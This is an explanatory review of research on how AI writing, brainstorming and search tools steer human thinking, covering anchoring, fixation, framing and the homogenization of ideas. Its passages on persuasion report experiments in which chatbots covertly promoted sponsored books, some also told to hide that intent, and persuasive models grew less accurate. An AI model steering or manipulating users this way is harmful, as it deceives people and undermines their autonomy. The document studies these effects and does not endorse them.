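# How AI brainstorming, writing and search tools steer human thinking unnoticed

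## How an AI tool can shape what a person thinks

AI brainstorming, writing and search tools produce text in answer to what a person types. Most run on a large language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Some are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and others are built into email programs, word processors and search engines. Over a billion people use such models every week, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers use them to research and compare products.

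An AI tool *steers* a person when its output changes what they think, write or look for, whether or not anyone intended the change. For example, someone who asks for café names and gets ten puns will probably consider more puns than they would have otherwise. The term is neutral, so it also covers a summary that moves a reader from a false belief to a true one.

### Where the help enters

When an AI tool lists ideas, it usually does so early, before the person has settled on anything. The person then picks, combines or rejects items, but many of the ideas they consider come from the list. People also come across AI ideas without asking for them, in text that others have posted. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) call this "passive exposure" in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, and think more people probably see AI output this way than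 produce it themselves.

*Co-writing* is writing while an AI system offers continuations, in the middle of a sentence or between two, that the writer can accept, change or ignore. In the tool that Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues built for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), suggestions appeared in grey about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing. Writers often stop to work out what to say next, so a suggestion can arrive before they have finished the thought. One of the 19 people whom Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." In older theories of writing, writers begin by searching their memory for something to say. Bhat and colleagues argue that when continuations are on the screen, writers begin by judging a ready-made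 sentence.

An *AI search summary* is an answer that an AI system writes and a search engine shows with, or instead of, a list of links. People see it after asking a question and before reading any source. Someone with a list of links sees several headlines side by side and still has to choose which to open. With a summary, the system has already selected the information and worded the answer. Salvi and colleagues likewise point out that shoppers can scroll past the advertisements on a results page, whereas in a conversation one model both picks the products and describes them.

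AI tools can influence a person's thinking even more deeply when they analyse a question. A person asks whether to change jobs, or why a clinic's waiting times have grown, and the system replies with the considerations that matter and perhaps a verdict. This helps with *sensemaking*, which means gathering scattered information on a question and organising it into an understanding one can act on. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who combines separate bits of evidence with prior beliefs. A system that supplies the considerations has a good deal of influence over the conclusion, even if the person draws it alone.

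In practice these kinds of help overlap. Abdulhai and colleagues let 55 people use a chatbot however they liked while writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some asked for arguments, and some asked for a review of their draft. Others wrote one paragraph and had the model write the rest, and others had it write the entire essay.

### Anchoring, fixation and framing

Long before chatbots, psychologists had described several ways an outside suggestion can influence thinking. One is *anchoring*, in which the first value or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Buyers tend to offer more for a used car advertised at £9,000 than for the same car at £7,000. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members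 that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People had no reason to trust the wheel, but they often have some reason to trust an AI's estimate, which makes it harder to tell anchoring from sensible use of advice.

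*Fixation* is difficulty in thinking past an example one has been given. For example, a host asks a friend what to cook, the friend suggests lasagne, and the host can then think only of other pasta dishes. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, in *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, describe the experiments with which Jansson and Smith began the study of fixation among designers in 1991. Designers had to invent objects such as a bicycle rack for a car or a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some first saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, and they tended to repeat the flawed features even when told to avoid them.

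*Framing* is the choice of which aspects of a question to emphasize, and it affects the answer people reach. A train that is "on time nine days in ten" sounds better than one that is "late once a fortnight", but for a weekday commuter the two descriptions are equivalent. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between saving 200 lives for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Most chose the certain option. When a second group got the same choice worded in terms of deaths, most chose the gamble.

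A figure or verdict from an AI system can act as an anchor, a list of ideas can cause fixation, and every summary or analysis frames its subject. But people working alone are subject to all of these effects too. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, the median answer was 2,250. For students who saw the same product starting from 1, it was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Each group had anchored on the first few steps of its own arithmetic. People also fixate on their own ideas. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas from others* describes an experiment with about 120 students in which those who saw no example stuck to their own first idea even more closely than the others stuck to the example they were given.

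Showing that AI output influences people proves less than it seems to, because something else would have influenced them anyway. An AI tool might differ in that it can influence many people in the same direction. If forty people each get stuck on a different first idea, the group still has a variety of ideas.

### Steering and open persuasion

A chatbot can also argue openly for a view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by almost 11. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But a person in such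 a conversation can see which side the chatbot is on, and can discount what it says or look for counterarguments.

Definitions of persuasion generally include an aim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness. But an AI tool can steer people without a goal. For example, a model may favour one side of a question because its training text did, without its developer knowing. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", and note that such a model "may be opinionated by accident", with leanings that vary by user and product.

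In experiments, Salvi and colleagues secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book. When an ordinary search page moved sponsored titles up the results, 22.4 percent of people chose one, about what chance would give. When a chatbot was instructed to talk people into sponsored titles, 61.2 percent chose one. This is a borderline case of persuasion, because the researchers intended the influence but the users did not know of it. Such experiments help show what people fail to notice, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary tools, which may not have been set up to steer anyone.

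### What "unnoticed" can mean

A user may miss the slant in a tool's output, and researchers test this by asking. Jakesch and colleagues had people write with an assistant set to favour one side of a debate, then asked whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Salvi and colleagues asked whether people had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Only 22.3 percent of people who used the chatbot set up to persuade reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6 percent when the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent. Those who noticed bias could usually name the right books.

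Whether people report bias depends on how they understand the question. In another version of the experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned people beforehand and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored", yet many still did not report the promotion afterwards. The researchers suspect that people did not count labelled advertising as bias. Knowing about a slant evidently does not always stop it from influencing people. Even with the warning and labels, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

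A user may also deny having been influenced. To test for this, Jakesch and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed that the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. They were in control in the sense that nobody forced them to accept one. A denial can also be correct, since some people in any experiment are unaffected. Denials are evidence of unnoticed influence only when most of a group denies being influenced but the group's answers have shifted.

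Finally, users cannot see what they would have thought alone, even if they are alert and honest and spot every slant. Once they have read a suggestion, they cannot go back and write the essay without having read it. In Luchins's water-jar experiments, which Neroni and colleagues also describe, people solved five puzzles that all needed the same long sequence of pourings, and later met one that only a simpler method could solve. Many declared it insoluble and had no way to tell from their own experience that they were wrong. Luchins knew it could be solved only because he had also given it to people who had not done the earlier puzzles, and they solved it quickly.

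Studies of this kind of unnoticed steering need a comparison group of people who don't use the tool, and there is no good substitute. Recording people's views beforehand helps, but views also drift on their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot had people judge whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. Before any AI appeared, people slightly favored one answer in the first block of trials (52.2 percent), but no longer did in later blocks (49.2 percent). A simple before-and-after study could have credited a change like that to the AI. If researchers randomly assign the tool, practice and tiredness should affect both groups alike, and the remaining difference is the tool's effect, give or take chance.

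A comparison group can show that people using a tool shifted as a group, but not which of them the tool steered. The choice of comparison also matters. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw other people's ideas, which is different from testing whether AI ideas are better or worse than no examples at all.

### How researchers measure sameness

*Homogenization* means that different people's outputs become more alike than they would be without the tool. *Collective diversity* is how much a group's ideas or texts differ from one another. It does not measure how original any single idea is.

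To measure how similar two texts are, researchers use a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Treated as vectors, the embeddings of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. *Embedding similarity* is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

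similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. Ashkinaze and colleagues defined the distance between two ideas as one minus their similarity, and measured a group's diversity by the median distance over all pairs. This score can respond to phrasing as well as content, so four different ideas worded by one chatbot may look more alike than they are.

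Suppose a town library wants more visitors and asks four people for one idea each. Each person does the task twice, once alone and once with a chatbot, with no memory of the other attempt, which no real experiment can arrange. Judges rate every idea from 1 to 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Person | Idea alone | Rating | Idea with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lend out drills and ladders | 3 | Evening repair talks by local experts | 4 |
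| Ben | A weekly chess night | 4 | Evening quiz with local authors | 5 |
| Chloe | Homework help from pensioners | 6 | Evening readings by pensioners and pupils | 7 |
| Dev | A seed swap in the garden | 7 | Evening garden talks by local growers | 8 |

Four people make six pairs, and each pair has a similarity.

| Pair | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.15 | 0.55 |
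| Ana and Dev | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Ben and Dev | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chloe and Dev | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Every idea got better, and the median distance between the ideas fell from 0.75 to 0.40. All four people have good reason to be pleased with the chatbot, but the library wanted four different things to try and now has four versions of an evening event. None of the four could have discovered this loss of variety by examining their own idea, because it shows only when the ideas are compared.

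AI suggestions do not always make people's ideas more alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse set of ideas, though the individual ideas were no more creative.

*Effect size* measures how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between people. The most common version, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The library ideas average 5 without AI and 6 with it, a difference of 1. The spread is calculated from each unaided rating's distance from 5 (2, 1, 1 and 2). The squares of these distances add up to 10, and dividing by 3 (one fewer than the number of people) and taking the square root gives 1.83. The spread with AI is the same, so d = 1 / 1.83, or about 0.55. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average idea with AI would be rated higher than about 71 percent of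 the ideas without it. A related measure, g, corrects for small samples, and for these eight ratings it is 0.48.

Jakesch and colleagues scored the opinions in people's posts from −1 to 1 and found a difference of 0.29 between those who wrote with a slanted assistant and those who wrote without one. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation, 0.58, gives an effect size (d) of 0.5. They call this large, but a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

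The same calculation would mislead if someone treated the six similarities like six separate people. Ana appears in three of the pairs, so one unusual idea from her would shift half the similarities. A group of four therefore yields a single observation of diversity, and a researcher needs many groups before the average means much. For this reason, Ashkinaze and colleagues ran many separate "worlds" side by side, in which earlier participants' ideas became the examples for later ones.

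## Three views of what AI help does to thinking

Researchers who study AI help mostly agree that it influences people, but disagree about how much that matters. Some think the tools narrow and redirect thinking in ways that users cannot detect. Others consider the influence modest and much like that of books, teachers and search engines. Still others think the outcome depends on how developers build the tools and how people use them. These views can overlap. Hila Lifshitz of Warwick Business School, for example, argues that today's tools narrow ideas and that better ones would widen them.

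### Individual gains and collective losses

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, make a broad case that the tools narrow thinking. All three work at the University of Southern California (USC), and their review covers language, opinions and styles of reasoning. Combined with what others in this camp have written, the argument has four steps:

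1. An AI tool improves each user's work, so people have good reason to use it.
2. Many users rely on a few models, which give similar answers.
3. The users' work becomes more alike, and the group loses variety.
4. Nobody can see the loss in their own work, and it costs each person little, so nobody has a reason to correct it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. On the second, Sourati and colleagues point out that a few companies supply most of the models, which offer millions of people the same completions. Even a small, closed group produces some variety, they argue, because its members have lived different lives. A system that everyone consults may supply an answer before those differences have any effect. Switching to a rival company's model may not help much. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which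 Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people and found that the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's.

Chatbots usually pick at random among likely words, so predicting the next word need not reduce variety. A common explanation for why AI reduces variety leaves this out. Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School says in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* that a model predicts the most likely next word, and "by definition, that's average". Suppose that 40 of every 100 people would paint a bedroom white and the other 60 would choose 60 different colours. A model that always gave the most likely answer would recommend white to everyone, but one that matched the human proportions exactly would recommend white only 40 times in 100, with no loss of variety.

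So something else must contribute to the narrowing, possibly the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces variety of style and expression. Developers can turn up the randomness of a model's answers, but according to *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), the answers remain more clustered than people's.

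The narrowing may also favour some cultures over others. Sourati and colleagues expect it to pull people towards the norms of English speakers and of richer countries, because training text overrepresents them. In a 2025 paper, *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward Western styles and diminish cultural nuances*, Mor Naaman of Cornell University, Dhruv Agarwal and Aditya Vashistha reached a similar conclusion about co-writing with AI.

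The library example showed the third step, in which every idea improves but the group loses variety. That loss can outweigh the improvement. Suppose twenty teams are looking for a treatment for the same disease. Without AI, each team has a different idea with a 10 percent chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. With AI, each team's chance doubles to 20 percent, but all twenty arrive at the same idea, so the chance that any of them finds a treatment falls to 20 percent.

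That is an extreme case. If the twenty teams with AI had ten different ideas among them, the chance would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, slightly better than without AI. Whether a loss of variety makes a group worse off therefore depends on how much variety the group loses and how much better its ideas become.

If all twenty teams share one idea and one of them gives up the tool, that team's chance of success falls from 20 to 10 percent, while the chance that at least one team finds a treatment rises from 20 to 28 percent. Patients benefit but the team is worse off, which is the reason for the fourth step, the claim that nobody will correct the loss.

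But this assumes that a team gets full credit for a success even if nineteen others had the same idea. If the twenty teams split the credit equally, each can expect about 1 percent of a success, compared with nearly 10 percent for a team with its own idea. So people do have a reason to avoid common ideas where originality is rewarded, as it is for inventors and novelists.

They still have to know that others have had the same idea, and like the four people in the library example, they cannot tell this from their own idea. As *The convergence paradox* puts it, "A market can be monocultural, yet the people within it feel distinctive." A team that would have chosen a different idea may discover the duplicates only when everyone publishes. Sourati and colleagues add that users may adopt a model's wording or framing without realising it, especially if nobody has told them which way the model leans.

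Some researchers expect the loss of variety to grow. Developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, and Sourati and colleagues worry that each round will pass on less variety. People who never use the tools could be affected too. Sourati told USC Dornsife that if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way, "I would feel a pressure to align with them". *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* warns that a loss of variety could eventually stall cultural progress, which depends on people building on what others have tried.

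### The case that the influence is ordinary

People who use AI tools tend to do better creative work. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis, pools 141 effect sizes from 44 studies comparing people who worked with AI to people who worked without it. The pooled effect was g = 0.54, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.81. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 71 percent of the people without it, or 61 to 79 percent across the interval.

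The true gain may be smaller, since the researchers warn of possible publication bias, in which studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none. The gains were also larger for non-experts than for experts, and larger in general creative tasks than in specialised ones. The scores measure the person and the tool together, so a good score for a story that a chatbot mostly wrote is weak evidence of what its user can now think of.

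People who worry about narrowing can accept all of this, because their own argument starts there. Answering them requires showing that the collective loss is small or harmless.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 19 studies of that loss in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found that it was small. They see it as a "gradual, scale-dependent reorganization of creative diversity" rather than a loss of creativity. They told Dolan that one person's work can get better while becoming more like other people's, and that what changes is "where and how creative diversity occurs".

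"Reorganization" suggests that the variety reappears elsewhere. The pooled estimate cannot show that, because it measures only how much more alike different users' work became. The two researchers do not think the effect is trivial. They compare it to fixation, but say that "scale and synchronicity" seem to amplify it. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a short paper with the same number of studies and effects, describes it as subtle in any one case but "consequential through widespread engagement with similar AI systems". The USC researchers hold a similar view.

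Alberto Acerbi, who studies how culture evolves, offers a more thorough reason for calm. He wrote *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age* before ChatGPT existed, when many people feared that fake news, echo chambers and targeted advertising were controlling what voters thought. In Cognition and Culture's *A précis of ‘Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age’*, he recalls that the research he read on celebrity advertising and social media influencers showed limited effects that depended on many other things. In many experiments, people copied others less than would have benefited them. He concludes that "we are not easily influenceable".

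Acerbi also argues from evolution that people would have stopped listening to others if doing so usually harmed them, so a way of exchanging information that has lasted should on average benefit everyone involved. He thinks research on digital media should start from this "presumption of good design". According to Jackson's (2020) *Review of Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age*, Acerbi also points out that people have always sought out others like themselves, and that the internet has, if anything, exposed them to more varied opinions.

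This is good evidence against the idea that people believe whatever they are told. It is weaker evidence about AI help, because people know that a celebrity in an advertisement is there to sell something. Most of the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did not know that their chatbot was promoting certain books, so they had little reason to be suspicious. The evolutionary argument has a similar gap, because people had a very long time to learn when to distrust other people but have had only a few years with chatbots.

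In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, agrees that AI models write by formula but defends formulas themselves: "Human culture is also pretty formulaic, and that is OK." He treats an AI model as a mechanised form of tradition. People writing letters of condolence, for example, have long borrowed phrases from other letters, and few mourners mind.

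It can even be an improvement when people come to think more alike. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which machine players discovered a strategy that people very rarely found, because they favored short-sighted solutions. People could learn it, apply it to new versions of the task and pass it on to later players. Most groups that began with machine players adopted it, while all-human groups mostly kept to the short-sighted strategy. A group loses nothing by agreeing on the better of two strategies, so the worry about losing variety applies mainly to questions that have many good answers or where nobody yet knows which answer is right.

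### The case that it depends on the tool and the user

Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton School, accepts that groups using ChatGPT produce ideas that are good but too similar, though he thinks this can be avoided. "Diversity is often overlooked, but it needs special protection," he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. He and his colleagues noticed that people often typed similar prompts, so some of the sameness may come from the users, who could vary their prompts with almost no effort.

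Lifshitz and Moran Lazar of Tel Aviv University blame how developers design the tools. According to Warwick Business School's *AI bubbles*, they distinguish exploitation, in which a tool puts popular and probable results first, from exploration, in which it exposes people to unusual ones. Most search engines and language models favour exploitation, which suits someone who wants a quick answer but is much less useful to a team looking for new ideas, because everyone gets the same familiar material. Lifshitz and Lazar call the resulting clusters of similar ideas "ideation bubbles".

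When researchers changed Google Search to show more varied results, people came up with twice as many distinct clusters of ideas. Experts benefited most, whereas in the meta-analysis of creative work, non-experts gained more. Lifshitz's explanation is that experts can get stuck in familiar patterns but are unusually good at connecting distant ideas once they see them. If so, who benefits from a tool depends partly on what the tool is for. A similar change to a chatbot might work less well, though.

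Others have made the same point in more theoretical work. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI pulls people towards the average when they defer to it, but can also help them combine knowledge in new ways, depending on how they engage with it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writers who use an AI system repeatedly. It distinguishes a single shared assistant from personalised assistants, which can preserve the differences between writers under some conditions.

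This shows that AI tools could preserve variety, but it is less clear that they will, because somebody has to want it. A company that asks fifty employees for ideas receives all of them, so it loses out when the ideas overlap and has a reason to pay for a better tool. No one has the same incentive for the novels, school essays and opinions of a whole country. Users may not insist on variety either. Sourati and colleagues cite a study in which writers tended to pick from the continuations on offer instead of writing their own instructions, and in effect deferred to the model whenever its text was "good enough".

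### When one source advises millions of people

Even if AI help influences each person no more than a teacher or a book does, it might still affect a society differently. Suppose that 10,000 people each have their own adviser, and that each adviser pushes that person's view on a question 5 points up or down at random. The pushes nearly cancel out, and the average view typically moves by about 0.05 points (5 divided by the square root of 10,000). If all 10,000 people consult the same adviser, each person is still pushed by 5 points, but the average also moves by 5 points because the pushes all go in the same direction.

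Human advisers vary more than a single model does, though they are not really independent of each other. Teachers share textbooks, and newspapers reprint the same agency stories.

Acerbi's own account of culture supports this concern. He thinks an idea's natural appeal has only a weak effect on whether it spreads. But this effect always pushes the same way, so on a large scale it can matter more than stronger influences that keep changing direction, such as the urge to copy famous people. A slight but constant lean in a popular AI model would have the same advantage.

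Broadcast television is a precedent for a few sources addressing a whole country. According to an essay in Quillette (2026), the United States had three channels in the 1950s, and the last episode of *Seinfeld* reached 76 million viewers in 1998. By 2019, with hundreds of channels, the finale of the top-rated show drew 18 million. The television audience scattered once it had more choice, but more choice of AI models may not have the same effect if the models all give similar answers.

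A chatbot is less uniform than television in one respect, because its replies depend on what each user types, while everyone who watched an episode of *Seinfeld* saw the same thing. A model can push everyone the same way only through tendencies that persist across many conversations, such as a bias towards one kind of solution or a political lean.

But television viewers knew that millions of others had seen the same thing and could argue about it the next day, whereas two people who privately get the same suggestion from an AI, in slightly different words, may each think of it as their own. AI models also help with a much wider range of tasks. Sourati and colleagues stress that earlier tools mostly affected particular tasks, while language models affect how people write, what they believe and how they reason.

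An "ordinary" influence can still be large. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* recommends comparing AI with earlier inventions for passing on culture. Some of these, such as Wikipedia, may have had limited effects, but many transformed societies, for good and ill. The comparison with books and teachers is reassuring about what AI help does to one person, but much less so about what happens when most of a population gets help from the same few models.

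### Where the views disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much variety is worth giving up for better individual work. Much of it is about facts that experiments can test:

- **How much variety do groups lose?** Twenty teams with ten better ideas may be as well off as twenty teams with twenty worse ones. If they have only two or three ideas left, they are not.
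- **Do the tools change what people say, or only how they say it?** Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, in which writing styles became more similar but the overall meaning did not change. If that is the usual pattern, the tools may be narrowing prose much more than thought.
- **Do people's own beliefs and judgements move towards the AI's, and do they notice?** Acerbi's work suggests that people should resist. But people can only guard against an influence they recognise.
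- **Does AI search show people less than a list of links would?** Ordinary search engines already favour popular results, so the fair comparison is with what people actually click on and read.
- **Does the sameness come from the models or from the people using them?** *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* describes images drifting towards a dominant style of portrait, but could not separate the models' habits from the users' taste. If taste is the cause, a better model won't change much.
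- **Do the effects fade when people stop using the tool, or build up over years?** Sourati and colleagues say that the long-term studies needed to answer this do not yet exist.
- **Do varied prompts and redesigned tools work outside experiments?** They may help people who have been told to look for variety and do little for everyone else.

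## Whether ideas produced with AI help become more alike

When different people use AI to come up with ideas, their ideas are usually somewhat more alike than those of people working without it. The pooled estimate with the most evidence behind it comes from *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, in which de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found an average of d = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average piece of work made with AI would score higher for similarity than about 63 percent of work made without it.

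Dolan reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. A few of the studies compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and these too showed a small loss of variety. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments, because fashions in essays and art also change for other reasons.

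An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger effect of AI help on the diversity of people's ideas, at g = −0.863, where the minus sign means that diversity fell. If distinctiveness follows a bell curve, the average work made with AI would be less distinctive than about 81 percent of work made without it. The meta-analysis covers 28 studies and 8,214 participants, but only four of those studies, with 1,017 participants, supplied the six effect sizes for diversity. With so few, a single result can change the estimate a lot, and dropping the most extreme one shrinks it to −0.656. One of the four studies also compared stories by people with stories by 60 AI models, which doesn't test how AI help affects people's ideas.

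The two meta-analyses may differ partly because they cover different mixes of tasks. Three of the six effect sizes came from business ideas and research proposals, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effects in constrained tasks like these. The smaller estimate deserves more trust because it draws on nearly five times as many studies.

### How different users arrive at the same ideas

The experiments that best show how the sameness arises used models that OpenAI has long since replaced. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) recruited 36 people and analysed the results of 33. Each person did two tasks with ChatGPT 3.5 and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt that offers vague advice such as "Turn it upside down". In one task, people suggested ways to make a stuffed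 toy more fun to play with. In another, they imagined what would happen if a great fog hid everything about people except their feet. They had eight minutes per task and were told to look for ideas that nobody else would think of.

The researchers measured how far each idea lay from the average of everyone's ideas on the same task. The distance was 0.28 with the cards and 0.24 with ChatGPT, a drop of about a seventh (d = 0.47). If other studies had a similar spread of scores, the pooled average effect of 0.334 would mean a drop of about a tenth. That loss is noticeable but much smaller than the one in the library example, where the distance between ideas fell by almost half.

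The researchers then measured how far each idea lay from the average of the same person's ideas, and found almost no difference between the cards (0.66) and ChatGPT (0.65). Fixation should have made each user's ideas more alike, but each user's list was about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards. The ChatGPT lists did overlap more with other people's, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar suggestions to different users. The study had only 33 people and could have missed a small amount of fixation, but the result is a reason to doubt de Rooij and Biskjaer's comparison between homogenization and fixation.

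People could see when their own list became repetitive and could do something about it. One complained about ChatGPT, "When I want more, I want different more." But like the four people in the library example, they couldn't tell when their ideas matched someone else's.

Most people made little effort to get unusual suggestions. Of the 36 recruits, 31 pasted the task straight into ChatGPT, so it answered nearly the same question each time. Fifteen copied ideas from its answers, though only one copied an entire answer without editing it. Almost two-thirds wrote down some ideas of their own before using ChatGPT, but their ideas were no more distinctive than those of people who used it first.

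The cards were also the same for everyone, and the researchers had thought they might cause more sameness than ChatGPT. They suspect this didn't happen because a card leaves the person to work out the idea, while ChatGPT's suggestions were already finished. Someone who draws "Turn it upside down" while thinking about stuffed toys has to decide what to turn upside down, and two people will probably decide differently. People also felt less responsible for their ideas when they used ChatGPT, crediting themselves with 48 percent of the responsibility on average, compared with 64 percent when they used the cards.

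One of the experiment's measures casts some doubt on the size of the loss. When the researchers sorted the ideas into categories by hand and counted the categories that only one person had used, the difference between ChatGPT and the cards was small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT users also covered about 27 percent more categories each. People may therefore have kept most of their rare ideas and added common ones, which would make the average idea more typical without removing much from the group's total.

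Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) found a similar pattern in fiction with 293 writers. The stories were eight sentences long, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*. Some writers worked alone, while others could get up to five three-sentence story ideas from a model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more alike, with similar plot points and structures. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which individual and group interests conflict, as they did for the twenty research teams.

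A three-sentence idea makes up a large part of an eight-sentence story. It would matter less in a novel, where the writer makes thousands of further choices, so the size of the effect in this experiment is a poor guide to its size in longer fiction.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) report the most extreme case, from a reanalysis of data that Lee and Chung collected on everyday creative tasks, such as thinking of a gift. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94 percent of the ideas overlapped with someone else's. Hardly anyone already has an idea for a toy like that, so people probably relied heavily on ChatGPT's suggestions. This was one task with an unusually narrow brief, and the model was GPT-3.5.

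### Whether the sameness is only in the wording

Similarity scores also depend on phrasing, so Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested whether wording could explain the sameness. They compared 200 ideas that MBA students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that students would buy for less than $50. The average similarity between ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 or 0.43 for GPT-4, depending on the prompt. When the researchers had a model reword all 400 ideas, 80 to 90 percent of the gap remained, which suggests that wording was not the main cause.

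This compares people with a model working by itself, so it shows the ideas available to users, not the ones they end up with. People who select and edit the model's ideas and add their own should produce more varied work than the model does, which may be why the effects are smaller in studies of users.

College-age Americans also rated how likely they were to buy each of these products, and 35 of the 40 most popular ideas came from GPT-4. The students' ideas that were least like any of GPT-4's tended to be less popular. The students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of products that were above average in both novelty and popularity. Much of the variety missing from GPT-4's ideas therefore consisted of odd products that few people wanted.

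That makes the loss less worrying for a company that wants a product to sell next year. It is less reassuring in fields where the best ideas look bad at first, because a survey of first impressions would also count those ideas as odd products.

### Why models give similar answers

Predicting the next word does not by itself reduce variety, as the bedroom example showed, but training on people's ratings can. In a common form of this training, the developer also penalises the model for moving too far from what it would have said before. The best balance between the reward and the penalty follows a simple formula:

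new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model recommends white bedrooms 40 percent of the time and each of 60 other colours 1 percent of the time. People rate white slightly higher than the rest, and β is small enough that this multiplies white's weight by 6. White's weight is now 240 (40 × 6) and the other colours' weights total 60, so the model recommends white 80 percent of the time. The chance that two users are both recommended white rises from 16 percent to 64 percent. A mild preference can have this effect because the training rewards each answer separately and gives no credit for variety.

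Anderson and colleagues cite evidence for this from an experiment by Padmakumar and He, in which people wrote short essays with either the original GPT-3 or a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Only the version with further training made different people's essays more alike. The comparison is unusually direct, but it covers only two models from one company, which limits how far the result can be generalised.

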